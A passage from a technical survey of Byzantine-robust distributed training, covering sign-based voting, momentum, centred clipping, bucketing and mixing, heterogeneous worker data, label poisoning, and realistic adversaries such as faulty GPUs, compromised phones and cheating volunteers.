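| 256 | 0.1 | 0.54 | Below 7% |
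| 1,024 | 0.2 | 0.58 | Below 14% |
| 4,096 | 0.4 | 0.66 | Below 24% |
| 16,384 | 0.8 | 0.79 | Below 37% |
| 65,536 | 1.6 | 0.95 | Below 47% |

The limit for blind inverters is one half in every row, so larger batches gradually close the gap between the limits for the two adversaries. While S is small, each fourfold increase in batch size nearly doubles the tolerated fraction of Byzantine workers. The gains shrink once p is high, and the last step quadruples the work and adds ten percentage points.

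Closer agreement also helps filters, because colluders who hide a shift within the honest workers' spread have to halve it when the spread halves. Larger batches also make the noise more symmetric, which helps because Krum and the median favor typical messages and ignore rare ones. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a gradient with density 3/x⁴ for x above 1. Its mean is 1.5 but its median is 1.26, and a server that takes the median gets 1.26 no matter how many honest workers it has.

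They also trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest workers each drew one example per round from the same data. With the median or the geometric median, accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common digits. Most messages in any round were based on those two digits, so the server treated the rest as outliers.

Larger batches take more computation per step. If the total number of examples is fixed, making batches four times as large leaves a quarter as many steps. To keep S constant, the batch must also grow fourfold each time the norm of the true gradient halves.

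### Momentum and attacks over many rounds

Momentum reduces the noise without requiring extra gradients. As in Signum, each worker bases its message on m, the running average of its gradients, instead of its latest gradient g. If the true gradient hardly changes from round to round, the noise in m has (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the variance of the noise in g. At β = 0.9 this is 1/19, the same reduction as a batch 19 times as large. On the third coordinate, S rises from 0.1 to 0.44, and the limit on omniscient adversaries rises from 7% to 25%. At β = 0.99 the limit is 46%, but m then averages over roughly 100 rounds, and the true gradient may change a lot in that time.

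Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some use of history is necessary. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' messages within each round. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan are all of this kind, and so is a majority vote without momentum. For any such algorithm there is a bowl-shaped loss on which adversaries can keep the error at or above the order of

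ασ²/μ

for as long as training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and μ measures how sharply the loss curves.

An example with one parameter x and 400 workers shows why. In the noisy case, every worker is honest and sends x − 20 with probability 5% and x otherwise. The true gradient is x − 1, so the best value of x is 1. In the attack case, 360 workers are honest and always send x, so the best value is 0. The other 40 are adversaries. Each round, they randomly draw a number from the distribution of how many workers send x − 20 in the noisy case, usually about 20. That many adversaries send x − 20, and the rest send x. The server receives the same mixture of messages in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 0.5 on average in at least one of them.

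The two cases differ only in who sends x − 20. In the noisy case it comes from different workers every round, while in the attack case it always comes from the same 40. Momentum makes this difference visible without the server keeping records. At β = 0.99, the workers in the noisy case all send values near x − 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. In the attack case, the 360 honest workers still send x. The median of the messages is now close to the true gradient in both cases.

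This works only if the adversaries are the same workers throughout. If an attacker can take over different workers each round, as Chen, Su and Xu allowed in 2017, the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new aggregation rule. The server starts from the previous round's result v and updates it by

v ← v + (1/M) Σ (mᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

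The server leaves a message unchanged if it is within a distance τ of v and pulls any other message back to that distance, so one adversary can move the result by at most τ/M. Suppose v = 0.5 and τ = 1, four honest workers send 0.9, 0.2, 1.1 and 0.7, and an adversary sends −1,000. The honest workers' differences from v are 0.4, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and the server shrinks the adversary's difference from −1,000.5 to −1. The five differences add up to −0.1, so the new result is 0.5 − 0.1/5 = 0.48.

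One such step per round is usually enough, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of workers, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number. τ must be large enough that the server doesn't cut honest messages short, but small enough to limit adversaries' influence. Choosing it is difficult because the right value depends on how far apart the honest messages are, which the server doesn't know.

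The proven guarantee is numerically weak. It covers at most 10% adversaries and bounds the squared error by 4,000αρ². With 10% adversaries, the result could be 20 times as far from the honest average as two honest messages typically are from each other. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constants.

The rate of convergence is more informative. With momentum and a rule that meets their definition of robustness, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over K rounds, is at most of the order of

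√((σ²/K)·(1/M + α)).

This goes to zero as K grows, so the permanent error disappears, but training takes longer. Ignoring constants, it needs about 1 + αM times as many rounds to reach the same gradient as without adversaries. With ten adversaries among 100 workers, that is 11 times as many. The theorem requires 1 − β to shrink as 1/√K, so longer runs need a β closer to 1. A fixed β of 0.9 lowers the permanent error but doesn't remove it.

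In tests on CIFAR10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Without it, all the rules, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy when five colluders sent the small shifts described by Baruch and colleagues. With momentum, centred clipping came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, both against these shifts and against 11 adversaries who reversed the average honest gradient.

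Momentum suits workers that take part in every round. A phone that the server picks once in several hundred rounds would send an average of badly outdated gradients. Jin and colleagues prefer methods that don't require workers to store anything between rounds, for a similar reason.

### Giving several workers the same data

Workers can also agree more closely if they process the same examples. In *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*, Sohn, Han and colleagues (2020) divide each round's examples into as many parts as there are workers and give each part to several workers. Each worker computes a sign for every part it holds and sends the majority sign to the server, which then takes the majority of the signs it receives.

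With a suitable assignment, the result is always the same as if the server had counted one honest vote per part. For five workers, one of them an adversary, the assignment is:

- Worker 1 gets part 1.
- Worker 2 gets parts 2, 3 and 4.
- Workers 3, 4 and 5 each get all five parts.

Suppose at least three of the five parts have a plus sign. Workers 3, 4 and 5 then find a plus. If part 1 has a plus, so does worker 1. If part 1 has a minus, at least three of the other four parts have a plus, so at least two of parts 2, 3 and 4 do, and worker 2 finds a plus. At least four of the five workers would therefore vote plus if they were honest, so one adversary can't change the majority.

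The workers process 19 parts instead of five, which is 3.8 times the work. To withstand two adversaries among five workers, the same construction gives every worker every part, so they do five times the work.

The noise determines whether this is better than using the same computation for larger batches. The table shows the chance that five workers find the true sign when one of them always votes against it. It assumes normally distributed noise, and S refers to a single part.

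| | p = 0.6 (S = 0.25) | p = 0.84 (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 48% | 88% |
| Two-stage vote, 3.8 times the work | 68% | 97% |
| Ordinary vote with batches 3.8 times as large | 63% | 99.6% |

Sharing data works better on the noisy coordinate because it cancels the adversary's vote completely. Larger batches work better on the clear coordinate, where honest workers with more data are almost never wrong. But larger batches need new examples, while the two-stage vote reuses the same ones.

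Sohn and colleagues also assign parts at random, which requires less work but makes protection likely rather than certain. Their proof for this version again requires each honest worker's p to exceed 1/(2(1 − α)), the condition for an ordinary vote against omniscient adversaries. A worker that votes on behalf of several parts has a higher p, so it meets the condition more easily.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with nine workers, three of them adversaries. The table shows how many minutes training took to reach each level of accuracy.

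| Average parts per worker | 60% accuracy | 79% accuracy | 88% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary vote) | 167 | 750 | Never |
| 2 | 60 | 352 | 609 |
| 3 | 26 | 123 | 394 |

These times include the extra computing, so the redundancy saved more time than it added. With two adversaries among only nine workers, the gain was much smaller, and training reached 89% accuracy in 334 minutes instead of 382. Halving the size of each part also reduces the extra computing. In a test with five workers, two of them adversaries, a total workload of 1.25 times the usual was enough to raise accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points over the ordinary vote.

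The method requires the server to control which data each worker receives. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this is possible in a data centre but not in federated learning, where each worker's data must stay private.

### When honest workers have different data

Larger batches and momentum reduce only the disagreement that comes from chance. If workers hold different kinds of data, their exact gradients differ, and a majority can be wrong even without noise or an adversary.

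Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, give an example with three honest workers, whose losses are (x − 1)²/2, (x − 2)²/2 and (x − 10)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 4.33. At x = 3, the workers' gradients are 2, 1 and −7. Their mean is −1.33, so x should increase, but two of the three gradients are positive, so a majority vote on their signs decreases x. Training ends at x = 2, where the slope of the average loss is still −2.33, and it ends there too if the server takes the median gradient instead.

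**Added noise.** Chen and colleagues' remedy is for each worker to add random noise to its gradient before taking the sign. This seems to contradict the rest of the section, but it restores information that signs discard. With a lot of noise, a worker's chance of sending a plus rises roughly in proportion to its gradient, so the worker with −7 sends a minus much more reliably than the others send a plus. At x = 3, the chance of a correct vote depends on the standard deviation of the noise:

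| Noise | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct vote | 0% | 18% | 58% | 57% | 51% |

Too much noise makes the vote nearly random. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap between the expected median and the mean shrinks in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. The resulting bound on the gradient falls only as the inverse fourth root of the number of rounds, compared with the inverse square root for averaging, and they conclude that signSGD may be a poor choice when workers' data differ greatly.

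Sampling noise can have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues gave each worker only one or two of the ten digits, signSGD got stuck if workers computed their exact gradients, but did better if they used batches of 128 examples. Larger batches are a good defence when workers have similar data, but they can make the vote worse when the data differ.

Informed adversaries can also exploit the noise. With a standard deviation of 5, the three workers' average sign accuracy is 0.56. In a large group with the same mixture of data, omniscient adversaries could then win by controlling 11% of the workers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that added noise makes the median less robust, and expect noise to help only when adversaries do less harm than the differences between workers' data.

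**Stochastic signs.** Jin and colleagues get the proportions exactly right. A worker with gradient g sends a plus with probability

(c + g)/(2c)

and a minus otherwise, where c is at least as large as any worker's gradient on that coordinate. Its expected vote is g/c, so the expected total always has the same sign as the true gradient. With c = 7 in the example, the vote is right 63% of the time.

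The expected total outweighs the omniscient adversaries only if there are fewer than |Σ gₘ|/c of them, where the sum runs over the honest workers. If all M honest workers have the same gradient and c equals its size, they can outvote up to M − 1 adversaries. In the example, the sum is −4 and c is 7, so in a large group with the same mixture of honest workers, the limit is 16% of all workers. A larger c lowers this limit.

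In the digit tests described earlier, with 31 honest workers, stochastic signs made the vote much more robust. When each worker had two kinds of digit, stochastic signs raised accuracy from 70.0% to 92.3% without attackers and from 47.4% to 84.5% with four attackers. These results use the best value of c for each coordinate and round, which is the largest gradient of any worker. A server that receives only signs doesn't have this value, and Jin and colleagues leave open how to choose c in practice.

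### Copying an honest worker

When workers' data differ, adversaries can do harm without sending anything false. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) calls this the mimic attack.

All the adversaries choose the same honest worker and send exact copies of its message in every round. No filter can tell the copies from the original because they are identical. The adversaries need to see that worker's messages, but they don't need to know the true gradient.

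Suppose ten honest workers have a gradient of +1 on some coordinate and ten have −1, so the true gradient is zero. Five adversaries copy a worker that has +1. The average rises only to 0.2, but the median jumps to 1 and the majority vote is now always positive, so both favor the data held by the +1 workers.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them adversaries. They also tested a fix called bucketing, in which the server randomly groups the messages, averages each group and applies its usual rule to the averages. The last column shows accuracy with groups of two.

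| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Averaging did best because the attack only changes how much weight each kind of data gets, and averaging changes that weight the least. Krum did worst because it uses only one message.

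Bucketing messages into groups of two halves the variance between them, but it can double the adversaries' share. Five adversaries among 25 workers can contaminate five of 13 groups, which raises their share from 20% to 38%. The server therefore can't use large groups unless adversaries are rare.

### Mixing each gradient with its neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* uses a fixed procedure instead of random groups. The server replaces each message with the average of the M − f messages nearest to it, including itself, where f is the number of adversaries the server is set to tolerate. It then applies Krum, the median or another rule to the mixed messages. In the mimic example, 15 messages equal +1 and ten equal −1, and the server averages the nearest 20 for each. A message of +1 becomes (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5 and a message of −1 becomes zero. The median falls from 1 to 0.5, closer to the true value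 of zero.

The guarantee uses the coefficient κ from the section on filters, which limits a rule's squared error relative to the spread of the honest messages. Mixing changes κ to at most

8f(κ + 1)/(M − f).

Mixing greatly improves the bound when adversaries are rare. With one adversary among 100 workers, the bound for Krum falls from 6.1 to 0.6. With four among 17, it rises from 8.7 to 24, so the theorem doesn't explain why mixing also helped in the paper's tests, which had that many adversaries.

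The tests used handwritten digits, with very different data at each worker and a momentum of 0.9. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks, including mimic, small shifts and reversed gradients. Training without adversaries reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
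| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

These figures somewhat overstate accuracy because they record the best value reached at any point in training. Even so, mixing had the best worst-case accuracy with every rule. It did worst against the small shifts and the reversed average, while under the mimic attack accuracy stayed at 96% or higher. However, the server has to compare every pair of messages, so its work grows with the square of the number of workers, as it does for Krum.

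### How many adversaries any method can tolerate

No method can remove the problem completely, because the server can't tell whether a strange message comes from an adversary or from an honest worker with unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in the bucketing paper that the squared length of the final gradient can stay as large as about αζ², where ζ² is the mean squared distance of the honest workers' true gradients from their average. This limit holds for any algorithm, any number of rounds and any batch size.

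Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, refined this by letting the differences between workers grow with the gradient. They assume that

mean of ‖∇fᵢ − ∇f‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f‖²,

where fᵢ is the loss of honest worker i, f is the average of these losses and the mean runs over the honest workers. G measures differences that remain at the minimum. B measures how much the workers' gradients differ in proportion to the overall gradient. If one of two workers has the loss x²/2 and the other's loss is flat, their gradients are x and 0, which gives G = 0 and B = 1.

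Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless the adversarial fraction is below

1/(2 + B²).

The limit is one half for B = 0, but a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2. Below the limit, the squared length of the gradient can still remain as large as

αG²/(4(1 − (2 + B²)α)).

For Chen and colleagues' three losses, G² is 16.2 and B is zero. If honest workers differ by that much and 10% of all workers are adversaries, no method can guarantee a slope below about 0.7.

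The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. In both, one group of workers has losses with a minimum at zero, another group of equal size has losses with a minimum far from zero, and the remaining workers have nearly flat losses. The first group is adversarial in one situation, and the second group is adversarial in the other. The nearly flat losses hardly affect the honest minimum, so its location depends on which group is honest, and the server has to guess. A larger B allows flatter losses and a greater distance between the two possible minima.

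In a test with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, Allouah and colleagues found that four rules failed when more than a quarter of all workers were adversaries, even with mixing. This would fit a limit of one quarter, which B² = 2 gives, but not a limit of one half.

Large models may avoid part of this limit. If a model can fit every honest worker's data at once, all the honest workers' gradients vanish at the same point, so G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then converge fully even though the workers' data differ, as long as B² is small compared with 1/α. The honest workers' gradients grow closer together as training goes on, so adversaries must send gradients closer to theirs to avoid detection.

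### The best guarantees in 2026

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, bring these results together for any rule with a known κ. Without momentum, the squared length of the gradient falls to a floor of the order of

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

Momentum removes σ² from the error floor, leaving κG²/(1 − κB²). The floor therefore no longer depends on sampling noise, but it still depends on how much the honest workers' data differ. With or without momentum, the rest of the error shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds.

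They also proved matching lower bounds, so the analysis can't be improved when κ is all that is known about a rule. The proof uses an artificial rule that makes the largest error κ allows in every round, so a particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, could still do better. The condition κB² < 1 is restrictive for existing rules. Krum's κ is about 6 when adversaries are rare, so B has to be below about 0.41.

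Ruan and colleagues found the same division when they trained on handwritten digits with 17 honest workers and robust rules. With one example per batch and similar data, momentum brought accuracy close to that of plain averaging, while training without momentum did much worse. With 64 examples per batch and very different data, momentum made almost no difference, and a gap from plain averaging remained.

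Other recent work speeds up convergence or weakens the assumptions. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice, which roughly halves the variance of a worker's message compared with ordinary momentum. A second version needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds to reach a gradient of length ε, while ordinary momentum needs 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by 8 instead of 16. Karimireddy and colleagues reached the faster rate in 2021 for workers with the same data. The newer method also allows compressed messages and workers with different data.

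*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) lets the curvature of the loss grow with the gradient instead of making the usual assumption that it has a fixed limit. The server uses a robust rule to combine the workers' momentum and takes a step of fixed length in the resulting direction. The length of the gradient falls in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of rounds, the same rate as in Ruan and colleagues' result, down to a floor set by κ and the differences between the workers' data.

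In November 2026, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* extended this analysis to Muon and to other ways of measuring the length of a step. Signum has the same structure, since its vote takes the sign of the median of the workers' momentum vectors, which fixes the size of the step in every coordinate. The analysis might therefore lead to a proof that Signum withstands informed adversaries, which the theorems about majority voting don't provide because they exclude momentum.

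## Which adversary real training systems face

The strongest guarantees protect against workers that may send anything, but the defences that provide them reduce accuracy or require more computing or time. Whether they are worth using depends on what can corrupt a worker in practice. The most likely causes are faulty chips, false training data, hijacked phones and volunteers who cheat.

### Faulty hardware

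Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error. It is rare on any one GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the computing in training, but routine in large runs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored language-model training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

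While training its Gemini 2.5 models, Google immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this happened in about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats confirmed a hardware error, or about one in every 6,700 training steps.

The share of faulty workers can be much larger than the share of faulty chips, because one worker in a large run is often a group of chips that together hold a copy of the model. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's fleet can corrupt data. At that rate, with 100 chips per worker, about 10% of workers would contain a faulty chip. But these workers send correct gradients most of the time. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the computations that had exposed defective GPUs. Some GPUs made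 an error every time, while others made one as rarely as once in 100 million runs.

Faulty chips resemble blind adversaries because they don't coordinate, and their errors don't depend on the true gradient or on other workers' messages. However, they don't quite fit Bernstein and colleagues' definition, in which an adversary fixes its multipliers before it sees its own gradient, because a chip's errors can depend on its inputs. On one GPU that Lei and colleagues examined, errors occurred only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

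This difference matters for the majority-vote theorem because a fault that reversed only positive values would make a worker vote minus on every coordinate, which does more harm than inversion wherever the true gradient is positive. But so few workers make errors in any round that the vote should still succeed on most coordinates.

Most real faults change the gradient much less than inversion does. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and compared each with a healthy machine. The largest error in a gradient was 5.1% of the correct gradient's length, whereas inversion produces an error of 200%. During pretraining, the loss looked the same as on healthy machines, although the parameters slowly drifted away from those of the healthy machines' models. But on one machine,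 the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a question-answering task, and the model's accuracy was zero instead of 90.8%.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced artificial faults by flipping single bits in the inputs to a small language model's matrix multiplications. Each input number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and digits. Flipping bits in the sign or digits had no noticeable effect on the model, but flipping exponent bits raised the loss or produced values that were not numbers. When the fault occurred during the gradient computation, the gradient's length sometimes rose from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹.

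*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such errors can be so large. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping exponent bit j multiplies a number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. If the highest exponent bit of a gradient of 0.001 flips, the gradient becomes about 3 × 10³⁵ and dominates the whole update. If the next bit flips instead, the gradient becomes about 5 × 10⁻²³, which only removes one contribution from the average.

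Inversion is therefore a poor model of the faults that matter most, even though it is the worst blind attack on an unweighted vote. Averaging is vulnerable to huge values. Limiting the length of the averaged gradient, as Altenbernd and colleagues did, keeps the step small but doesn't restore its direction. Scaling a gradient of length 10¹⁹ down to length 1 leaves almost nothing of the honest workers' contributions. Checking for infinities and NaNs doesn't help much either, because they made up only about 1% of 600 million corrupted values in the simulated faults of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

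A sign vote would limit the harm from a huge value, but a data centre has a lower-overhead option, which is to repeat a computation on another chip with the same data. Two healthy chips that perform the same operations in the same order get exactly the same result, so sampling noise no longer hides errors. Zheng and colleagues found that enforcing a fixed order changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

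Meta uses this method on its AMD chips. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's system compares every pair of GPUs in a host machine and removes the host from use if one GPU does not match any of the others. This is a vote in which healthy GPUs are always right, so p = 1 and the limit for omniscient adversaries, 1 − 1/(2p), is one half, the same as for blind ones.

Other checks compare results less often or on the same chip:

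- Lei and colleagues looked for signs of error during training and repeated only suspicious computations, which slowed training by 0.86%.
- Park, Kim and colleagues, in *SpareTrain*, ran every operation twice, partly in time when the GPUs would have been idle. This cost 3% to 14% on up to 32 GPUs.
- Ma and colleagues propose a spare worker that repeats one other worker's computation in each step. With 100 workers, this would take about 1% more computing.

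Some of these checks rely on the fault being blind. A hostile owner could give the same false answer twice, and so could a chip whose error is the same every time. Xia and colleagues' defence relies on blindness even more. It multiplies the loss by a power of two so that the gradients fall in a range where bit flips usually shrink them. This would do nothing against someone who chooses the false values.

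Testing chips before training misses many faults. Zheng and colleagues found that a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year after it. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, the manufacturer's tests caught two of eight faulty machines. The faults they found recurred on the same devices, so removing a device solved the problem, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who can move to another machine.

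For a company that owns all its machines, the evidence supports assuming that errors are rare, uncoordinated and blind, but can be of any size. Defending against Byzantine workers would take more resources than checking the computations. Filters such as Krum can also lower accuracy when there are no adversaries, and they need each worker's gradient separately, whereas data centres usually sum the gradients in transit. Neither approach to aggregation helps if a bug in the shared software corrupts every worker at once.

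### False labels

Someone who can change a worker's training data but not its software is harder to classify. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who changes only labels. The worker still follows the protocol exactly, but computes the gradient it sends from the false labels. For example, users of an organisation's email system could mark spam as legitimate to mislead the filter that learns from their reports.

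In a simple classifier, called softmax regression, the gradient for each class is the input multiplied by the predicted probability of that class, minus one if it is the labelled class. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat these probabilities:

| Class | Probability | Multiplier if the label is "cat" | Multiplier if the label is "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
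| Horse | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The false label makes the gradient about three times as long and changes its direction, but it can't turn the gradient into an arbitrary vector. Peng and colleagues prove that the gradient is never more than twice as long as the input, whatever the label.

As the model improves, the gradient from a false label grows relative to the gradient from the correct one. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the two other classes 0.01 each, the gradient from a false label is 57 times as long as the correct one and points almost the opposite way. An attacker may therefore have much more influence on examples the model already gets right.

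Peng and colleagues compare two distances. The first, ξ, is the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. The second, A, is the largest distance between a mislabelling worker's gradient and that average. Both refer to exact gradients, without sampling noise. Using momentum, they prove that the squared length of the gradient falls to a floor of the order of

α²A² with averaging, and ρ²ξ² with a robust rule,

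where ρ measures the rule's error and is at least α/(1 − 2α) when α is below one third. They also prove that no rule that treats all workers alike can guarantee a floor below the order of α²·min(A², ξ²).

If honest workers have similar data, ξ is small and a robust rule can do much better than averaging. If their data differ so much that ξ is about as large as A, averaging reaches the best possible order. The table compares the bounds in that case, ignoring constants. FABA is a filter that repeatedly discards the message farthest from the average.

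| Rule | Floor | Relative to averaging at α = 10% | At α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | α²ξ² | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | α²ξ²/(1 − 2α)² | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA | α²ξ²/(1 − 3α)² | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping | αξ² | 10 | 3.3 |

The comparison makes the trimmed mean look better than Peng and colleagues' proof does, because it omits a factor in the proof that can grow with the number of honest workers. But these are upper bounds, so the true differences between the rules may be smaller.

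Averaging can be more accurate than a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values. For example, eight honest workers might have a gradient of 0 on some coordinate, while a ninth honest worker, with unusual data, has −9. The honest average is −1. A tenth worker with false labels sends 3. Averaging all ten gives −0.6, which is off by 0.4. The trimmed mean discards the honest −9 as well as the false 3 and returns 0, which is off by 1. But if the tenth worker could send 1,000, the average would be 99.1 and the trimmed mean would still be 0.

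Peng and colleagues tested this with ten workers, one of which had false labels. In one attack, that worker replaced each label b from 0 to 9 with 9 − b. In another, it used the label that the current model considered least likely. The results depended on how the honest workers' data differed:

- With similar data, averaging was clearly worse than the robust rules for softmax regression on handwritten digits. For neural networks on digits and CIFAR10, most rules came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.
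- With moderately different data, FABA and LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, did best in softmax regression. In the neural-network tests on CIFAR10, averaging did about as well as these two and better than the trimmed mean and centred clipping.
- When each worker had only one of the ten classes, averaging did best, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. No rule reached the accuracy of training without an attack.

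The last setting is extreme because the mislabelling worker held all the examples of one class, so the model could not learn that class from the honest workers. In a further test with very uneven data, averaging did best even when no labels were changed. Part of its advantage therefore comes from not discarding honest workers and is unrelated to the attack.

False labels may also do less harm to performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that Byzantine failures hurt this performance, called generalisation, more than data poisoning does. The analysis measures how much the final model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. If this change is never more than ε, the average gap between the loss on the training data and on new data is also at most ε, for either kind of adversary. A Byzantine worker can make the change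 larger by reacting to the gradients it observes, which a worker that follows the protocol on fixed false data can't do.

### When false data can imitate any attack

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict Peng and colleagues. It proves that false data can achieve the effect of any gradient attack in personalised federated learning, where each participant has its own model but also learns from the others. The proof requires the system to guarantee that a participant who supplies enough honest data will probably get an accurate model.

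The proof relies on the guarantee that the system learns reliably from enough consistent data. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the attacker starts from the model it wants, generates random inputs and labels them as that model would. Because these examples are consistent, the system will learn from them too. The attack worked in tests on linear regression and classification.

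In linear regression, where labels are numbers instead of classes, an attacker who sees the current model can make a worker that follows the protocol send any vector v by giving it one false example. With parameters x, an input a and a label b, the loss is ½(x·a − b)² and the gradient is (x·a − b)a. The attacker chooses the input a = v and the label b = x·v − 1. The term in brackets is then 1, so the gradient is exactly v.

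The two papers differ in what they let the attacker choose. In Peng and colleagues' paper, the attacker changes only labels and has as many examples as everyone else, and the proof of a limit on A applies to a classification task. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' paper, the attacker invents inputs and needs enough of them to determine a model. A system that accepts any input, any numerical label and any number of examples may therefore have to treat its data suppliers as Byzantine. Limiting all three makes it more realistic to assume a weaker attacker.

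If people can only mislabel examples in a classification task, it is reasonable to assume that the adversary is bounded, but not that it is blind, since it may know the correct labels and the current model. Assuming a Byzantine adversary instead does little harm when workers have similar data, because filters then work about as well as averaging or better. When workers have very different data, filters discard honest workers and can do more harm than the false labels.

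### Phones

An attacker who breaks into a phone can send any message and read the current model, so the worst case is the right assumption about what the attacker can do. But Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that at most 0.01% of phones are compromised, which is thousands of times lower than the share in most of the experiments described so far.

If only 0.01% of messages are false, it hardly matters whether the adversaries are blind or omniscient, as long as the server limits the length of each message. If the false messages are inverted, the expected average is 99.98% of the true gradient. If they point directly against the true gradient and are ten times as long as it, the expected average is 99.89% of it. In a sign vote, omniscient adversaries would win on average only on coordinates where S is below about 0.0001.

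If the length of messages isn't limited, even one phone can choose the whole average in any round it joins. Messages limited to a small length can still plant a backdoor, especially one for inputs so rare that honest users' data don't correct it.

Peng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that averaging is robust in real federated systems, but object that it covers only systems where fewer than 0.1% of workers attack and that it has no theoretical support. Their own result extends the case for averaging to systems where 10% of workers have false labels, but does not cover workers that send arbitrary messages.

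The estimate of 0.01% also depends on how hard it is to join. It would not hold for a service where an attacker could register thousands of fake phones, or for ten hospitals that train a model together, where one compromised hospital is 10% of the total. For large phone networks with reliable registration, the best-supported assumption is that very few workers are Byzantine. A server that prepared for 20% Byzantine workers would need a strong filter, which would often discard the contributions of unusual users because phones hold very different data.

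### Volunteers on the internet

Open training projects have no single owner and no list of approved participants. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that evaluates and compares participants' contributions and rewards the good ones. Its developers used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and anyone could contribute without registering. Lidin and colleagues later used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

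Participants in such a run can learn a lot about one another. In the larger run, they had to receive the accepted contributions in order to average them, which gave them far more information than a worker gets in signSGD with majority vote. If a participant can also see the others' published contributions before sending its own, it can adapt its message to theirs in the same round.

Rewards give people a reason to cheat even if they don't want to harm the model. The easiest way to get paid without doing the work may be to copy someone else's contribution. Copies are harmless if everyone has similar data, but otherwise they have the same effect as the mimic attack.

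Both projects require participants to compress their contributions, which limits how much data they send but not necessarily how large the values are. The main protection is therefore the validator's evaluation of each contribution. Relying on that evaluation brings back the weaknesses of reputation systems, where participants can behave well until they have a good score and then misbehave. It also requires a validator that everyone can trust.

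*Agora* limits what an adversary knows by giving each machine only part of the model, so no participant ever has all the parameters. An adversary can't compute the full gradient alone, which makes it harder to prepare attacks that start from an honest update. But it can corrupt the intermediate results it passes on, and these affect every later part of the model. Averaging and voting over complete gradients don't apply to such messages unless several machines compute the same part.

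Repeating a computation to check it is also less reliable here than in a data centre. Volunteers own different kinds of GPUs, which may perform the same additions in different orders and get slightly different results. The check must therefore allow small differences, and an adversary can hide small distortions among them.

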